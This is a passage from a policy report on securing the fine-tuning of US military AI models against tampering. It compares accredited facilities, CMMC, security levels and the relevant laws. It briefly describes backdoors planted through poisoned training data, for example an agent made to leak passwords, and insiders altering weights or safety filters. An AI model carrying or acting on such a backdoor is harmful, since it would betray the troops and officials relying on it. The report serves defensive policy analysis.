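Accredited systems have also tended to get new chips late. AWS began selling B200 machines commercially in May 2025 (AWS, *Amazon EC2 P6-B200 instances powered by NVIDIA B200 GPUs now generally available*, 2025) and announced them for one GovCloud region almost exactly a year later (AWS, 2026). The delay seems to be shrinking, since the next chip, the B300, went on commercial sale in November 2025 and had reached GovCloud by May 2026 (AWS, *Amazon EC2 P6-B300 instances are now available in the US East*, 2026).

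Secret systems may be further behind. In February 2025, AWS added machines with up to eight L4 chips, each with 24 gigabytes of memory, to its Secret Region (AWS 2025). Eight of these chips could hold a 70-billion-weight model, which takes 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, but could not retrain all of it. AWS may have installed better chips there since. A chip that is half as fast adds only hours to most fine-tuning jobs, turning a four-hour job into an eight-hour one, but could add weeks to large reinforcement-learning runs.

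Approval is usually the longest wait. Preparing ChatGPT for GenAI.mil took about seven months, and Anthropic's facility and staff clearances took 18 months. A ready-made environment can shorten this. Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (2026) reports that Northrop Grumman was the first to use a new AWS service with a provisional authorization at IL6, and that its first workload would otherwise have taken months. Amazon says the service is open only to organisations overseen by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which supervises contractors' classified work. A start-up without that status would have to obtain it first.

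How much the rule slows updates depends on whether the official approves each model or the training system. If each new model needs its own seven-month authorization, the military will always have old models. If the official approves a training system once, with a procedure for importing new base models, a later update may need only a file check, a few days of training and a round of testing.

### Small firms and the suspended audits

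The Pentagon has just had this argument over CMMC, its cybersecurity certification programme for contractors. Under Phase II, due to begin in November 2026, many contractors handling controlled unclassified information (CUI) would have needed an outside security assessment before winning contracts. The department suspended Phase II in July. Its announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (Department of War, 2026), said that compliance was driving innovative companies out of defence work and would delay new capabilities.

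The Small Business Administration (SBA), the federal agency that represents small firms, estimates that compliance can cost a small firm about $593,800 with an outside assessment and $388,600 with a self-assessment (SBA, 2026). More than 120,000 small firms would have had to comply, and there were about 100 approved assessors. If every firm had needed an outside assessment and each assessor had finished one a week, the first round would have taken 23 years. Officials put the cost of the later phases to small and medium-sized firms at more than $7 billion a year, and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, warned in March that some suppliers would leave (The Next Web, *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out*, 2026).

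The SBA's figures suggest that ending outside assessments would save a firm only about a third of the cost. The rest pays for security that contractors still have to provide, because the suspension left the underlying contract duties in force. The SBA was campaigning for the suspension, so its estimates may be too high.

Many contractors agreed with the pause. The Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses, and its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said over half were in favor, SC Media reports. Firms that expected the pause to save them money had good reason to reply, so they may be overrepresented.

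Critics object that self-assessment had already failed. The Next Web points out that inspectors general had repeatedly found contractors not doing what they had attested to, and calls the interim arrangement the honour system that CMMC was meant to replace. Arrington (2026), a former Pentagon chief information officer, argues in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* that this is the wrong time to loosen the standard. Kovacs (2026), in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, describes two industry surveys that also support this objection.

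A third survey, by the assessment company Redspin, found that most respondents already had or were still pursuing the middle level of certification, and that security spending had barely changed (reported in MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*). This suggests many contractors can bear the cost. The survey is weaker evidence about firms that never entered the market, and Redspin earns money from certification.

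An accredited-training rule would apply to far fewer companies than CMMC, since most suppliers of bolts or uniforms don't train models. But it could be a heavy expense for AI start-ups, because a small firm with one defence contract has little revenue to cover a fixed cost of several hundred thousand dollars. A shared system run by the government or a large host would spread that cost across many users but not eliminate it. National Law Review warns that a contractor who tunes models in a government cloud may have to include that cloud in its own CMMC assessment.

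### The case for speed

Some officials object to the delay more than the expense. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for access to the newest models within 30 days of public release, faster authorizations, and for offices to accept one another's authorizations more often. Lee, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, describe a "barrier removal" team that can waive requirements not set by statute. They expect the department to favour speed when it carries out Section 1513 of the 2026 defence authorization act, which calls for a security framework for military AI and requires the Pentagon to weigh the costs.

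The argument for speed is that people could also die because of the delay. If a better recognition model would help troops distinguish an ambulance from an armoured vehicle, they could hit an ambulance during the seven months they wait for it. The delay would be certain, whereas an attack on the training data might never happen. This argument is stronger the more the new model improves on the old one.

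This objection is weaker against a rule limited to training. The rule would not cover commercial models that the Pentagon uses without further tuning, so the 30-day target could still apply to them. The rule would delay only the versions that contractors modify, mostly during the first approval of the training system.

The White House has supported both sides. In June 2026 it issued an executive order on AI security and, three days later, a national security memorandum on adopting AI quickly. *Harden It or Ship It*, an analysis by the government-contracts law firm Ward & Berry, describes these as competing instructions to "secure it first" and "deploy it fast". Even the memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can materially modify a system without federal knowledge and approval. Controlled training would be one way to meet that requirement. But neither document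 has a formula for weighing security against speed, so Ward & Berry expect programme offices, which have fixed budgets of time and money, to make inconsistent decisions.

Kelly Loeffler, who heads the SBA, defended the CMMC suspension despite the growing threat of AI-assisted hacking. She said in an interview for the Washington Examiner's *Kelly Loeffler defends defense contractor cyber deregulation amid AI risks* (2026) that a 60-day review struck the right balance between security and the burden on firms. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in late October that the review had produced several short- and medium-term proposals. A training rule drafted now would have to fit whatever replaces the suspended audits.

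### Narrow, tiered or blanket coverage

The grades for data and harm allow three levels of coverage.

| Coverage | Jobs that must use an accredited system | Effect on the invented jobs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Those with a high grade for data or harm | Covers the drone and analysis models | Misses agents that could leak data from an unclassified network |
| Tiered | Those with a moderate or high grade for either | Covers the same two, and the logistics assistant once it can order parts | Depends on honest grading |
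| Blanket | All jobs that change weights | Covers all three | Spends scarce assessors on models that could do little harm |

Blanket coverage is the easiest rule to state and avoids arguments about grades, but it would repeat CMMC's mistake of creating more work than the assessors could do. If the Pentagon had five teams, each able to assess a training system in two months, they could approve 30 systems a year. If 300 contractors each wanted their own system, the last would wait ten years. The system for training the drone model might have to wait while the teams assessed dozens of systems for training assistants that answer questions about truck manuals.

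Narrow coverage avoids the queue but leaves a serious gap. An agent that handles routine requests on an unclassified network has no classified data and controls no weapon, but a backdoor like the one Pallakonda and colleagues planted could make it leak passwords.

Tiered coverage is the best of the three options if someone independent checks the grades. A programme manager with a deadline, or a contractor who wants to use its own machines, has a reason to understate how harmful a model is. The office that will use the model could propose the grade, since it knows what the model will do, and a security official outside the programme could approve it.

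The Pentagon could start with training jobs graded high and add those graded moderate once it knew how many systems its assessors could handle. Until then, contractors with moderate-grade jobs could keep provenance records and restrict write access on their own machines, which would also make it easier to move to an accredited system later.

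## Choosing the facility

A programme office that moves a training job to an accredited system can choose among five kinds of facility: the contractor's own network certified under CMMC, the contractor's cleared facility, a commercial cloud at IL5 or IL6, a commercial cloud for top secret data, or a computer owned by the Pentagon or the Department of Energy. The secrecy of the training data rules out some of them. The office then has to check who could change the weights at each remaining facility and whether its chips can handle the training.

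### What the impact levels measure

The impact levels come from the *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide*, which the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) first issued in 2015. An earlier scheme had six levels, but DISA merged level 1 into level 2 and level 3 into level 4, so the numbering has gaps.

| Level | Data | Separation from other customers | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public or low-sensitivity | Software only | Internet |
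| IL4 | CUI | Stronger software separation | The Pentagon's unclassified network, through a guarded gateway |
| IL5 | More sensitive CUI and unclassified national-security systems | Hardware apart from non-federal customers | As for IL4 |
| IL6 | Up to secret | Hardware apart from non-federal customers and from unclassified systems | The Pentagon's secret network |

The guide defines a level by how sensitive the data is and how much harm would follow if someone leaked it, altered it or made it unavailable. The definition therefore covers integrity, but the 2015 edition set the same moderate integrity baseline at every level, and programmes that needed more had to write it into their contracts. Moving a job from IL5 to IL6 adds cleared staff, more separation and a network cut off from the internet. These make tampering harder for outsiders, but they don't limit what an authorized engineer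 can do to a training set.

The guide stops at IL6. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls IL7 "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems, and DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* says it covers top secret and other highly sensitive information. The Pentagon itself used the term in a May 2026 press release. The parties could dispute what a contract requiring only "IL7" means, so the contract should name the network and the official who authorizes systems on it.

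A contractor's cloud system needs two approvals. DISA grants the cloud company a provisional authorization for its service. The programme's authorizing official then decides whether to accept the system that the contractor builds on top, including its training software and user accounts. A contractor who rents an IL5 cloud still needs the second approval.

### Five places to train

| Facility | Who approves it | Who administers it | Data it may hold | Chips for training | Attackers it is built to stop |
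|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's CMMC network | An approved assessor, a Pentagon team at the top level, or the contractor itself | The contractor's IT staff | CUI | Whatever the contractor buys | Outsiders stealing CUI; state hackers at the top level |
| Contractor's cleared facility | Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | The contractor's cleared staff | Secret or top secret, depending on the clearance | Often few | Spies, and hackers on the internet |
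| Commercial cloud at IL5 or IL6 | DISA, then the programme's authorizing official | The cloud company's staff | CUI at IL5, secret at IL6 | Recent at IL5, possibly older at IL6 | Remote hackers and other customers; at IL6, also foreign intelligence services |
| Commercial top secret cloud | An official of the intelligence or defence agency that uses it | The cloud company's cleared staff | Top secret | Mostly unpublished | Foreign intelligence services |
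| Government-owned computer | An official of the department that owns it | Government staff, or a contractor that runs the site | Varies by machine, up to nuclear secrets | Plentiful on a few supercomputers, but shared | Foreign intelligence services |

A CMMC certificate is the weakest of these approvals as evidence of integrity, because no government official accepts the risk of running the system and the standard behind it is narrower. CMMC's middle level uses 110 requirements from *Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations*, by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST wrote that standard by taking the government's moderate set of controls and removing those that did not directly protect confidentiality. One of the removed controls requires tools to detect unauthorized changes to software and information.

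The top level of CMMC adds 24 requirements from a second NIST list, including a check that nobody has altered the most critical software. The Pentagon did not select the list's rule that two people must approve sensitive operations. Banerjee and Aarne recommend such a rule for changes to training data. An office could still use a CMMC network for a job with a moderate harm grade if the contract adds the missing controls.

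A contractor's cleared facility has locked rooms, vetted people and a network with no route to the internet, but its team may be very small. If one engineer administers the machines, runs the training and keeps the log, their security clearance doesn't provide an independent check on the work.

In a commercial cloud, the cloud company's staff maintain the hardware and the contractor's engineers run the training, so the engineers cannot easily erase a log that the cloud company keeps. But the office also has to trust the cloud company's administrators, and Microsoft's use of escorted engineers in China showed how little an authorizing official may know about such staff.

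An approved cloud service may also lack the tools for training. One official told Vincent that GenAI.mil, which runs at IL5, gave users no access through an API, the interface that lets one program call another. The official could not build agents on the portal, and did four hours of government work in 20 minutes on a home computer. This was one user's experience, and other IL5 services offer far more, but it is a reason to check that a service can run the job before assuming its authorization is enough.

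Commercial clouds for top secret work have existed for years, mostly for intelligence agencies. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) describes a newer plan, announced in July, to put CoreWeave's AI cloud inside sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the sealed rooms where agencies store and analyse classified intelligence. CoreWeave rents chips to the biggest AI companies, and the defence contractor Leidos would handle accreditation, secure design and cyber operations. Constantin identifies clearance as the main constraint, ahead of chips. If so, a company with plenty of chips still needs a partner that can get a building and its staff approved.

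El Capitan, a government supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, has about 44,500 AMD chips that can train AI models. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the whole machine could complete a pre-training run of 10^26 operations in about 65 days. The analysis model's 4,700 chip-hours, including trial runs, would take about three days on 64 of the chips. But the Department of Energy bought El Capitan to simulate nuclear weapons and is unlikely to set aside the whole machine for two months. Contractors may also have to adapt their training software, since much of it is written first for Nvidia chips.

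### RAND's five levels for protecting weights

Impact levels rank the data, while RAND's security levels (SL) are based on the attacker. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) identifies 38 ways to steal a model's weights and sorts possible thieves by their resources. It then sets out five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable thief than the last.

| Level | Thief it should usually stop | Rough resources of the thief |
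|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person for days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person for weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people for months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers on a routine operation | 100 people for a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people for years, $1 billion |

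To reach the middle of the scale, a company has to keep the weights in few places, limit who can access them, and plan for a disloyal employee. RAND's team judged that no company could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would require help from national-security agencies.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) uses the scale to recommend stronger protection for more dangerous models, and some of its highest recommendations are for models that could automate AI research. The SL5 Task Force has been working on designs for the top level. The scale is useful to the Pentagon because it specifies the kind of attacker to defend against, whereas an impact level doesn't indicate how much money an attacker would need.

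The scale still measures protection against theft, and some of the best defences against theft do little against tampering. If the network limits outgoing data to one megabyte a second, a thief would have to copy without interruption for 39 hours to take the analysis model's 140 gigabytes of weights, which gives staff time to notice. The limit has no effect on poisoned training examples, because they are incoming data, and ninety of them at two kilobytes each total only 180 kilobytes.

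Encryption can keep an employee from reading the weights, but it does not stop an employee who is allowed to add training examples from planting a backdoor. Even an SL5 facility could train a model on data that a supplier had already poisoned, and protecting the weights from theft would not remove the resulting backdoor.

Tampering is in one respect easier to deal with than theft, because an altered model does harm only after somebody installs it. The government has a chance to catch the alteration before then, whereas a theft is complete when the copy leaves the building.

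Since Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent framework for integrity, an office comparing facilities has to find out for itself how many people could change the data, scoring programs or weights on their own authority, and whether any of them could also alter the log. A facility with two such people is safer for a targeting model than one with stronger physical security and 40 such people.

### The plan to train on classified data

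In March 2026 MIT Technology Review, citing an unnamed US defence official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's summary, *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a copy of a company's model would go into a data centre accredited for classified work and train there on classified material. Surveillance reports and battlefield assessments could become part of the model. Earlier training contracts had covered only older computer-vision models and commercially available data.

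Training a model on classified records is attractive because, as Engadget explains, the model could respond more accurately to a situation that resembles a past one the public never heard about. The companies involved would probably be OpenAI and xAI, which had just signed agreements with the department.

The Pentagon would remain the sole owner of the data, but it is unclear who would own the tuned weights. The weights would have to stay classified too, so the company could not use them to improve its public models. It would also have to leave a copy of its most valuable product in a facility that others control, and a developer might refuse for that reason alone.

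Company staff would see the data only in rare cases and with a security clearance. This protects the secrets but makes it harder to train the model well. The engineers who know the model best would have to explain bad results without seeing the examples that caused them. Government staff or another contractor would have to check the data for poisoning, and they may know little about how models learn. The published accounts of the plan deal with who may see the data, but rules about who may change it matter more for integrity.

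Before using any classified material, the Pentagon planned to test how well models performed after training on unclassified data such as commercial satellite imagery. The same trial could also test the facility's security without putting secrets at risk. Testers posing as attackers could slip altered images into a data delivery and see whether anyone noticed.

It is not publicly known whether any company has since trained a model on classified data. The closest evidence comes from the 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that the outlet obtained by suing the government. All four contracts refer to "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

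That phrase could mean fine-tuning, or it could mean that the companies listen to military users and improve their next general model. The contracts allowed the companies to receive benchmark data sets, which companies normally use to test a model but could also use to train one. Later amendments added items for the companies to deliver, but the government blacked out the descriptions.

Two other documents in the same release indicate that the Pentagon asked OpenAI to make its model refuse military requests less often, which suggests that it wanted changes in trained behaviour. The Pentagon and OpenAI both told The Intercept that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract contained no such term. A company can reduce refusals by rewriting a model's standing instructions, but fine-tuning is more thorough.

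### The May 2026 agreements

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) from Senator Warren's office points out that SpaceX was on the list partly because it now includes xAI. Oracle joined a few hours after the first announcement.

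Under the agreements as publicly described, the companies are to "deploy" their products at IL6 and IL7 for "lawful operational use". The stated benefits are combining data, understanding a situation and helping people make decisions. The published descriptions contain no commitment to train or fine-tune models on those networks, but the Pentagon has not released the full terms. A model adapted for military use has to be adapted somewhere, and if the companies do that work on their own machines and bring in the finished weights, the agreements leave the training as exposed as before.

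The announcement was also an early step. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies already had contracts while others were still settling details, and the Pentagon gave no dates or payment amounts. DefenseScoop could not determine whether all eight companies were authorized to operate on classified networks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that by September, users of Maven, Palantir's targeting and intelligence software for the military, had tried newer versions of ChatGPT and Grok.

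OpenAI has published more than the others about how control is divided. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment. OpenAI keeps full discretion over its "safety stack", the models and filters that check how people use the system, and can update the filters after deployment. Cleared OpenAI engineers help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. A contract amendment that The Intercept obtained allows the engineers to work alongside combat commands.

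This arrangement gives OpenAI a continuing role inside the classified system, which lets it check that nobody crosses the limits it set on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It also creates a concern about tampering, because it adds a group of people who can change how the whole system behaves by changing the filters, without changing the weights. The filters therefore need the same controls on changes as the model.

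The restriction to the cloud also limits the jobs OpenAI's agreement could serve. The company does not put its models on "edge" devices, meaning computers in the field such as the one inside a drone. The drone recognition model would therefore have to come from another supplier, and its weights would have to leave the facility where they were trained.

### The order for new high-security facilities

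The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) gave the president's science adviser and budget director 90 days to produce a roadmap for more computing, working with the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the director of national intelligence and the National Security Agency. The roadmap should include new AI computing facilities "with the appropriate high security requirements" and a range for testing national-security AI. Building the range depends on funding from Congress.

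The 90-day deadline passed in September. It is not publicly clear whether the officials finished the roadmap on time. The memorandum ordered a classified annex on the same schedule, so some of the planning may be secret.

The order might not help with training even if the government carries it out in full. The memorandum describes facilities to support new AI systems "operating at scale", and the White House's *Fact Sheet* describes them as places to run future systems. Running a model for a million users requires many of the same chips as training one, but a facility designed only to run models may lack the fast links between chips, the data imports and the write access that training needs.

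Congress was considering something similar in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. Section 1521 of a subcommittee's text from May 2026 would direct the Pentagon to plan and begin modernizing its top secret and special-access networks, including their computing infrastructure for AI. (Special-access programmes are secret projects with extra limits on who may know about them.) That would help the most secret jobs first, but many of the jobs that most need protection from tampering, such as the drone model, use data that is merely controlled.

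### Government-owned or commercially run

The strongest reason for the government to own the training computers is that it would control them. It could choose the administrators, inspect any log without asking a company's lawyers, and keep working if a supplier withdrew. OpenAI notes that it could end its agreement if the government broke the terms. A dispute like the one with Anthropic would be more disruptive if the company also ran the only place where the military could tune its models.

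Private organisations run both Livermore and Los Alamos for the Department of Energy, and their employees administer the supercomputers. The department owns the equipment and sets the rules, but an office that wants government employees to run the machines has to ask for that separately.

The government also can't train a model whose developer won't hand over the weights. Some developers will place them on a government machine under the right conditions. In 2025, for example, OpenAI agreed to run its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Open models avoid the problem because anyone can copy their weights to any facility. Michael said in May that the Pentagon had sought out open-source suppliers as well as companies that keep their models private, which gives it more choice of where to train.

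Commercial clouds have the advantage in capacity because a government data centre needs an appropriation and then has to be built. This matters mainly for large reinforcement-learning runs.

Shared administrators are a risk under either kind of ownership. A data centre saves money by having one team look after everybody's machines, so a single administrator recruited by an adversary might be able to reach every model there. To guard against this, the people who maintain the machines should not be able to edit training data, and a separate organisation should hold the logs.

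Tuning every model at one facility makes a compromise more damaging. Suppose ten sites each tune one military model, and each site has a 2 per cent chance a year of an undetected compromise. On average, 0.2 models a year would be compromised. If one site with the same 2 per cent chance tunes all ten, the average is still 0.2, but a compromise would affect all ten models in the same year. A single site lowers this average only if the concentrated money and staff make a compromise less likely there than at each of the ten sites.

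A single large site could well be more secure, because a small contractor can't afford the guards, monitoring and specialists of a large data centre. But the Pentagon has a reason to avoid relying on one site. Michael told reporters that relying on one company's model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute with Anthropic. If the Pentagon buys models from eight companies but tunes them all in one building under one team, one compromise could affect all of them, and users could no longer rely on using one model to catch another's errors.

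Two or three large sites run by different organisations would be a reasonable compromise. One might be a commercial cloud and another a government centre. Models that back each other up could then be tuned at different sites. A second site also allows updates to continue if a fire or an investigation closes the first, but it requires another round of accreditation and gives another group of people access.

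### Where the invented jobs would go

The analysis model trains on secret reports, so it must be trained in an IL6 cloud, at the contractor's cleared facility or on a government computer approved for secret data. The cloud could work even with older chips. The eight L4 chips in AWS's Secret Region machine could hold the model's weights and leave some room to train an adapter. At 15 to 40 per cent of the chips' peak speed, one pass through the 100 million fragments would take between 30 and 80 hours. That is tolerable for a single run, but 20 trial runs would take weeks.

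The drone model uses controlled imagery, so the law would allow a CMMC network. An IL5 cloud is the better choice because the harm grade is high and the cloud company can keep a log that the contractor's engineers cannot edit. The IL5 cloud also has recent chips.

Training the drone model on an IL6 system for extra safety could make it unusable. Staff treat anything made on a secret system as secret until a reviewer clears it, and no reviewer can read billions of weights to confirm that they hold no secrets. The military would then have to handle every drone carrying the model as if it held secret data, including drones that crash behind enemy lines. An office can get the stricter limits on write access on an IL5 system, without raising its classification, by requiring them in the contract.

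## Writing the requirement into law and contracts

A contractor doesn't have to use the facility that a programme office prefers unless a law or a contract requires it. By December 2026, American law required the Pentagon to protect its AI from tampering, and presidential policy opposed any material change to military AI without the government's approval. Outside classified work, neither specified where contractors had to train their models.

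### What contracts already require

Most Pentagon contracts contain a DFARS clause on safeguarding "covered defense information", which is roughly the CUI that a contractor receives or produces while doing the work. The clause applies to a training system when that system holds such information. If a contractor copies controlled imagery onto its own machines to train the drone recognition model, those machines must meet the 110 NIST requirements behind CMMC's middle level. If it rents a commercial cloud instead, the cloud must match the federal government's moderate security baseline, which is less strict than IL5. A separate CMMC clause sets out how the contractor must show that it complies.

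The safeguarding clause offers some protection against tampering. Contractors must report a cyber incident within 72 hours, and the definition covers unauthorized changes to information as well as leaks. If a hacker altered the labels on the imagery and someone noticed, the contractor would have to report it. The contractor probably would not have to report a labelling company that deliberately supplied false labels, because the company had permission to supply labels and did not break into any system.

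If the contractor trains the same model on public photographs, the safeguarding clause may not apply to the training machines. The contractor would then have to take only the 15 basic precautions that federal contracts require for ordinary contract information, such as limiting who can log in.

Even when the training imagery is controlled unclassified information (CUI), it is unclear whether the finished weights are too. A contractor who decides they are not could copy them to an unaccredited machine and fine-tune them further on public data. A training requirement therefore has to cover the weights as well as the data.

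Some AI contracts are outside the DFARS. Congress lets the Pentagon develop prototypes through "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from most procurement rules, and OpenAI's 2025 deal was one of these. Security terms apply to such an agreement only if the two sides write them in.

### Section 1513 and its missing location

The closest thing to a legal basis for requiring contractors to train AI on accredited systems is Section 1513 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, has the full text under *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). The section orders the Secretary of Defense to develop a physical and cyber security framework for the AI the department acquires. The Secretary must then amend the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS) "or take other similar action" to make contractors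 follow the framework.

A "covered entity" is anyone with a contract or other agreement with the department to develop, deploy, store or host covered AI. The phrase "other agreement" should cover other transactions. Covered technology means the acquired system and everything involved in developing and deploying it, including source code, weights, training methods, development data and the software used to evaluate whether the system is trustworthy. The drone model's public photographs would count as development data, although nobody would mark them as CUI.

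The definition of a covered entity leaves out subcontractors. A labelling firm hired by the drone contractor has no agreement with the Pentagon, so the section doesn't directly apply to it. The Pentagon could make the main contractor responsible for the firm's work, but the new regulation would have to include that duty.

The framework must deal with poisoned data, tampering, theft and insider threats. Its protections must be proportional to the national-security risk of theft or tampering, which supports grading training jobs by potential harm. But it must also prioritize the "most highly capable" systems that are likely to interest attackers. If officials take that to mean general-purpose language models, they may leave a small model built for drones until last, even though tampering with it could kill people more directly.

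For the top tier, the section requires protection similar to that of national security systems, a legal category that includes computers used for intelligence, commanding forces and operating weapons. Not all of these systems are classified. Under Committee on National Security Systems rules, agencies rate each system's confidentiality, integrity and availability separately. A system can therefore have strict integrity controls and only moderate confidentiality controls, which is the combination the drone model needs.

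Section 1513 requires this protection but does not specify a training facility, impact level or authorization to operate. A contractor could argue that its own network, run by its own administrators, gives similar protection, and the Pentagon would be free to accept or reject that argument. The section covers physical security and calls for requirements that fit the separate tasks of developing, storing and hosting a model, so the Pentagon could require accredited systems for fine-tuning without a new law.

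The section requires narrowly tailored rules where practicable, and the Secretary must weigh the security benefits against any slowdown in AI development and deployment. A rule covering every training job would be hard to defend because it would delay the truck-manual assistant for little benefit. The tiered rule would be easier to defend, since it leaves such jobs out. Because the Secretary only has to weigh delay, the Pentagon could still decide that a safer targeting model is worth a wait of several months.

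### Progress by late 2026

A companion provision, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a department-wide AI security policy. The policy must cover model tampering and supply-chain attacks, and include standards for auditing and monitoring AI systems so that nobody can corrupt them unnoticed. Section 1512 also required a report to Congress by 31 August 2026 on gaps in the department's defences. The section applies to the department, so it would affect contractors only through later contract terms.

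Sections 1512 and 1513 are easy to confuse. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes Section 1512 as referring to data poisoning and to extending existing security frameworks, but both references are in Section 1513, so anyone drafting a clause should work from the enacted text.

Section 1513 sets no deadline for its framework. *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a note to contractors from the law firm Crowell & Moring, gives only one fixed date, 16 June 2026, when the Pentagon owed Congress a status update. The Section 1512 policy was due at the same time. It is not publicly clear whether the Pentagon met either deadline, and by early December there was no public sign of the contract clause that Section 1513 requires.

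CMMC is a discouraging precedent. As Crowell & Moring point out, it began with the defence act for fiscal 2020 and became final only in autumn 2025. At that pace, a rule under Section 1513 would be final in late 2031. The Section 1513 framework is also supposed to build on CMMC as far as feasible, but the Pentagon suspended part of CMMC in July 2026, and officials can't easily extend a scheme that is under review.

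### The ban on unapproved changes

The White House memorandum on national-security AI, NSPM-11, deals more directly with changes to a model. Under its policy, no company or adversary should be able to disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on, prevent its use, or "materially modify" it without federal knowledge and approval. Agencies are to achieve this through contract clauses or other means.

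The memorandum is an order to officials, so it binds a contractor only once its terms are in a contract. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects contracts to include those terms.

The memorandum doesn't define a material modification. The size of a change is a poor guide to whether it is material, because even a small adapter can contain a backdoor. For fine-tuning, the safest reading is that any change to the weights or the adapter is material until a government official decides otherwise. Changes to the model's standing instructions and to the filters around it should be treated the same way.

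The policy is also unclear about when it begins to apply. A contractor could argue that nobody depends on a model still in training, so no approval is necessary before delivery. That reading would exclude the stage at which tampering is easiest. The memorandum's wording supports the opposite reading, because it defines AI security as protection "from design through deployment" and includes data pipelines and labelling systems in the technology to protect.

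The policy also concerns what companies are able to do, and a contract that only forbids unapproved changes leaves the contractor able to make them. An engineer working on the contractor's own machines could alter the weights the night before delivery, and the government might never know. An accredited system with a log that the engineer can't edit would record the change. NSPM-11 does not mention accredited training, but an agency probably can't meaningfully approve changes without some control over the systems where people make them.

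As the main penalty, agencies are to end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the policy. A single unapproved change would probably not lead to termination. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each one to two presidential assistants within 30 days.

More detailed rules should follow. The memorandum gave officials 90 days, until early September, to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems, and 120 days, until early October, to draft baseline AI security practices and submit them for White House review. A rule on training would fit naturally in the baseline. Public sources do not make clear whether either document is finished.

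### Proposals in Congress

Several bills in 2026 would give the Pentagon more information about how contractors protect their models. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes one that senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand put forward in October. It would require large AI contractors to tell the Pentagon who has access to their weights and training, and to certify at least every 90 days that this information is still accurate. Contractors would have 72 hours to report a national-security incident such as the theft of weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model.

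The bill would apply to companies that have AI deals worth $100 million or more and meet other conditions. The four large AI contracts of 2025, worth up to $200 million each, would probably meet that threshold, but a start-up's $10 million contract to tune the drone model would not. A large contractor could fully comply while training on unaccredited machines, as long as it described its security accurately.

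Gillibrand's earlier bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), has more useful wording for a training clause. It defines covered contracts to include those for training and fine-tuning. Contractors would have to report incidents including unauthorized changes to fine-tuning data, checkpoints, safety filters and the mechanisms for updating a model. The Pentagon would have to add the reporting clause to existing contracts within 90 days of enactment, whereas new procurement clauses normally apply only to new contracts.

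It also has two weaknesses that a drafter should avoid copying. The duty to report covers only companies that develop or provide a "frontier" model, a term the Secretary would apply to large general-purpose models, so the maker of a small targeting model might not have to report. And a contractor must report altered training data within 72 hours of discovering it but has seven days to report a backdoor, which is at least as urgent if troops are already using the model.

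The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the fiscal 2027 defence act, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), has a section on insider-threat reporting by large AI contractors, with a heading that closely resembles the October bill's title. Other sections cover security standards for AI agents, prototypes of secure AI data centres, grants to help small businesses pay for CMMC assessments, and an AI "bill of materials". In software, a bill of materials lists a product's components. For a tuned model, it could list the base model, data sets and training software, the first things a provenance record needs.

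A House subcommittee text from May proposed a programme to track AI incidents from development through to operation, according to the House Armed Services Committee. The committee released the final version of the act, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), on 8 December 2026, when it was still a bill (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). Section 234 provides for a pilot of automated tools for managing the security of data in AI systems. Such tools might help an office find out who can edit a training set, but the pilot would not require contractors to use an accredited system.

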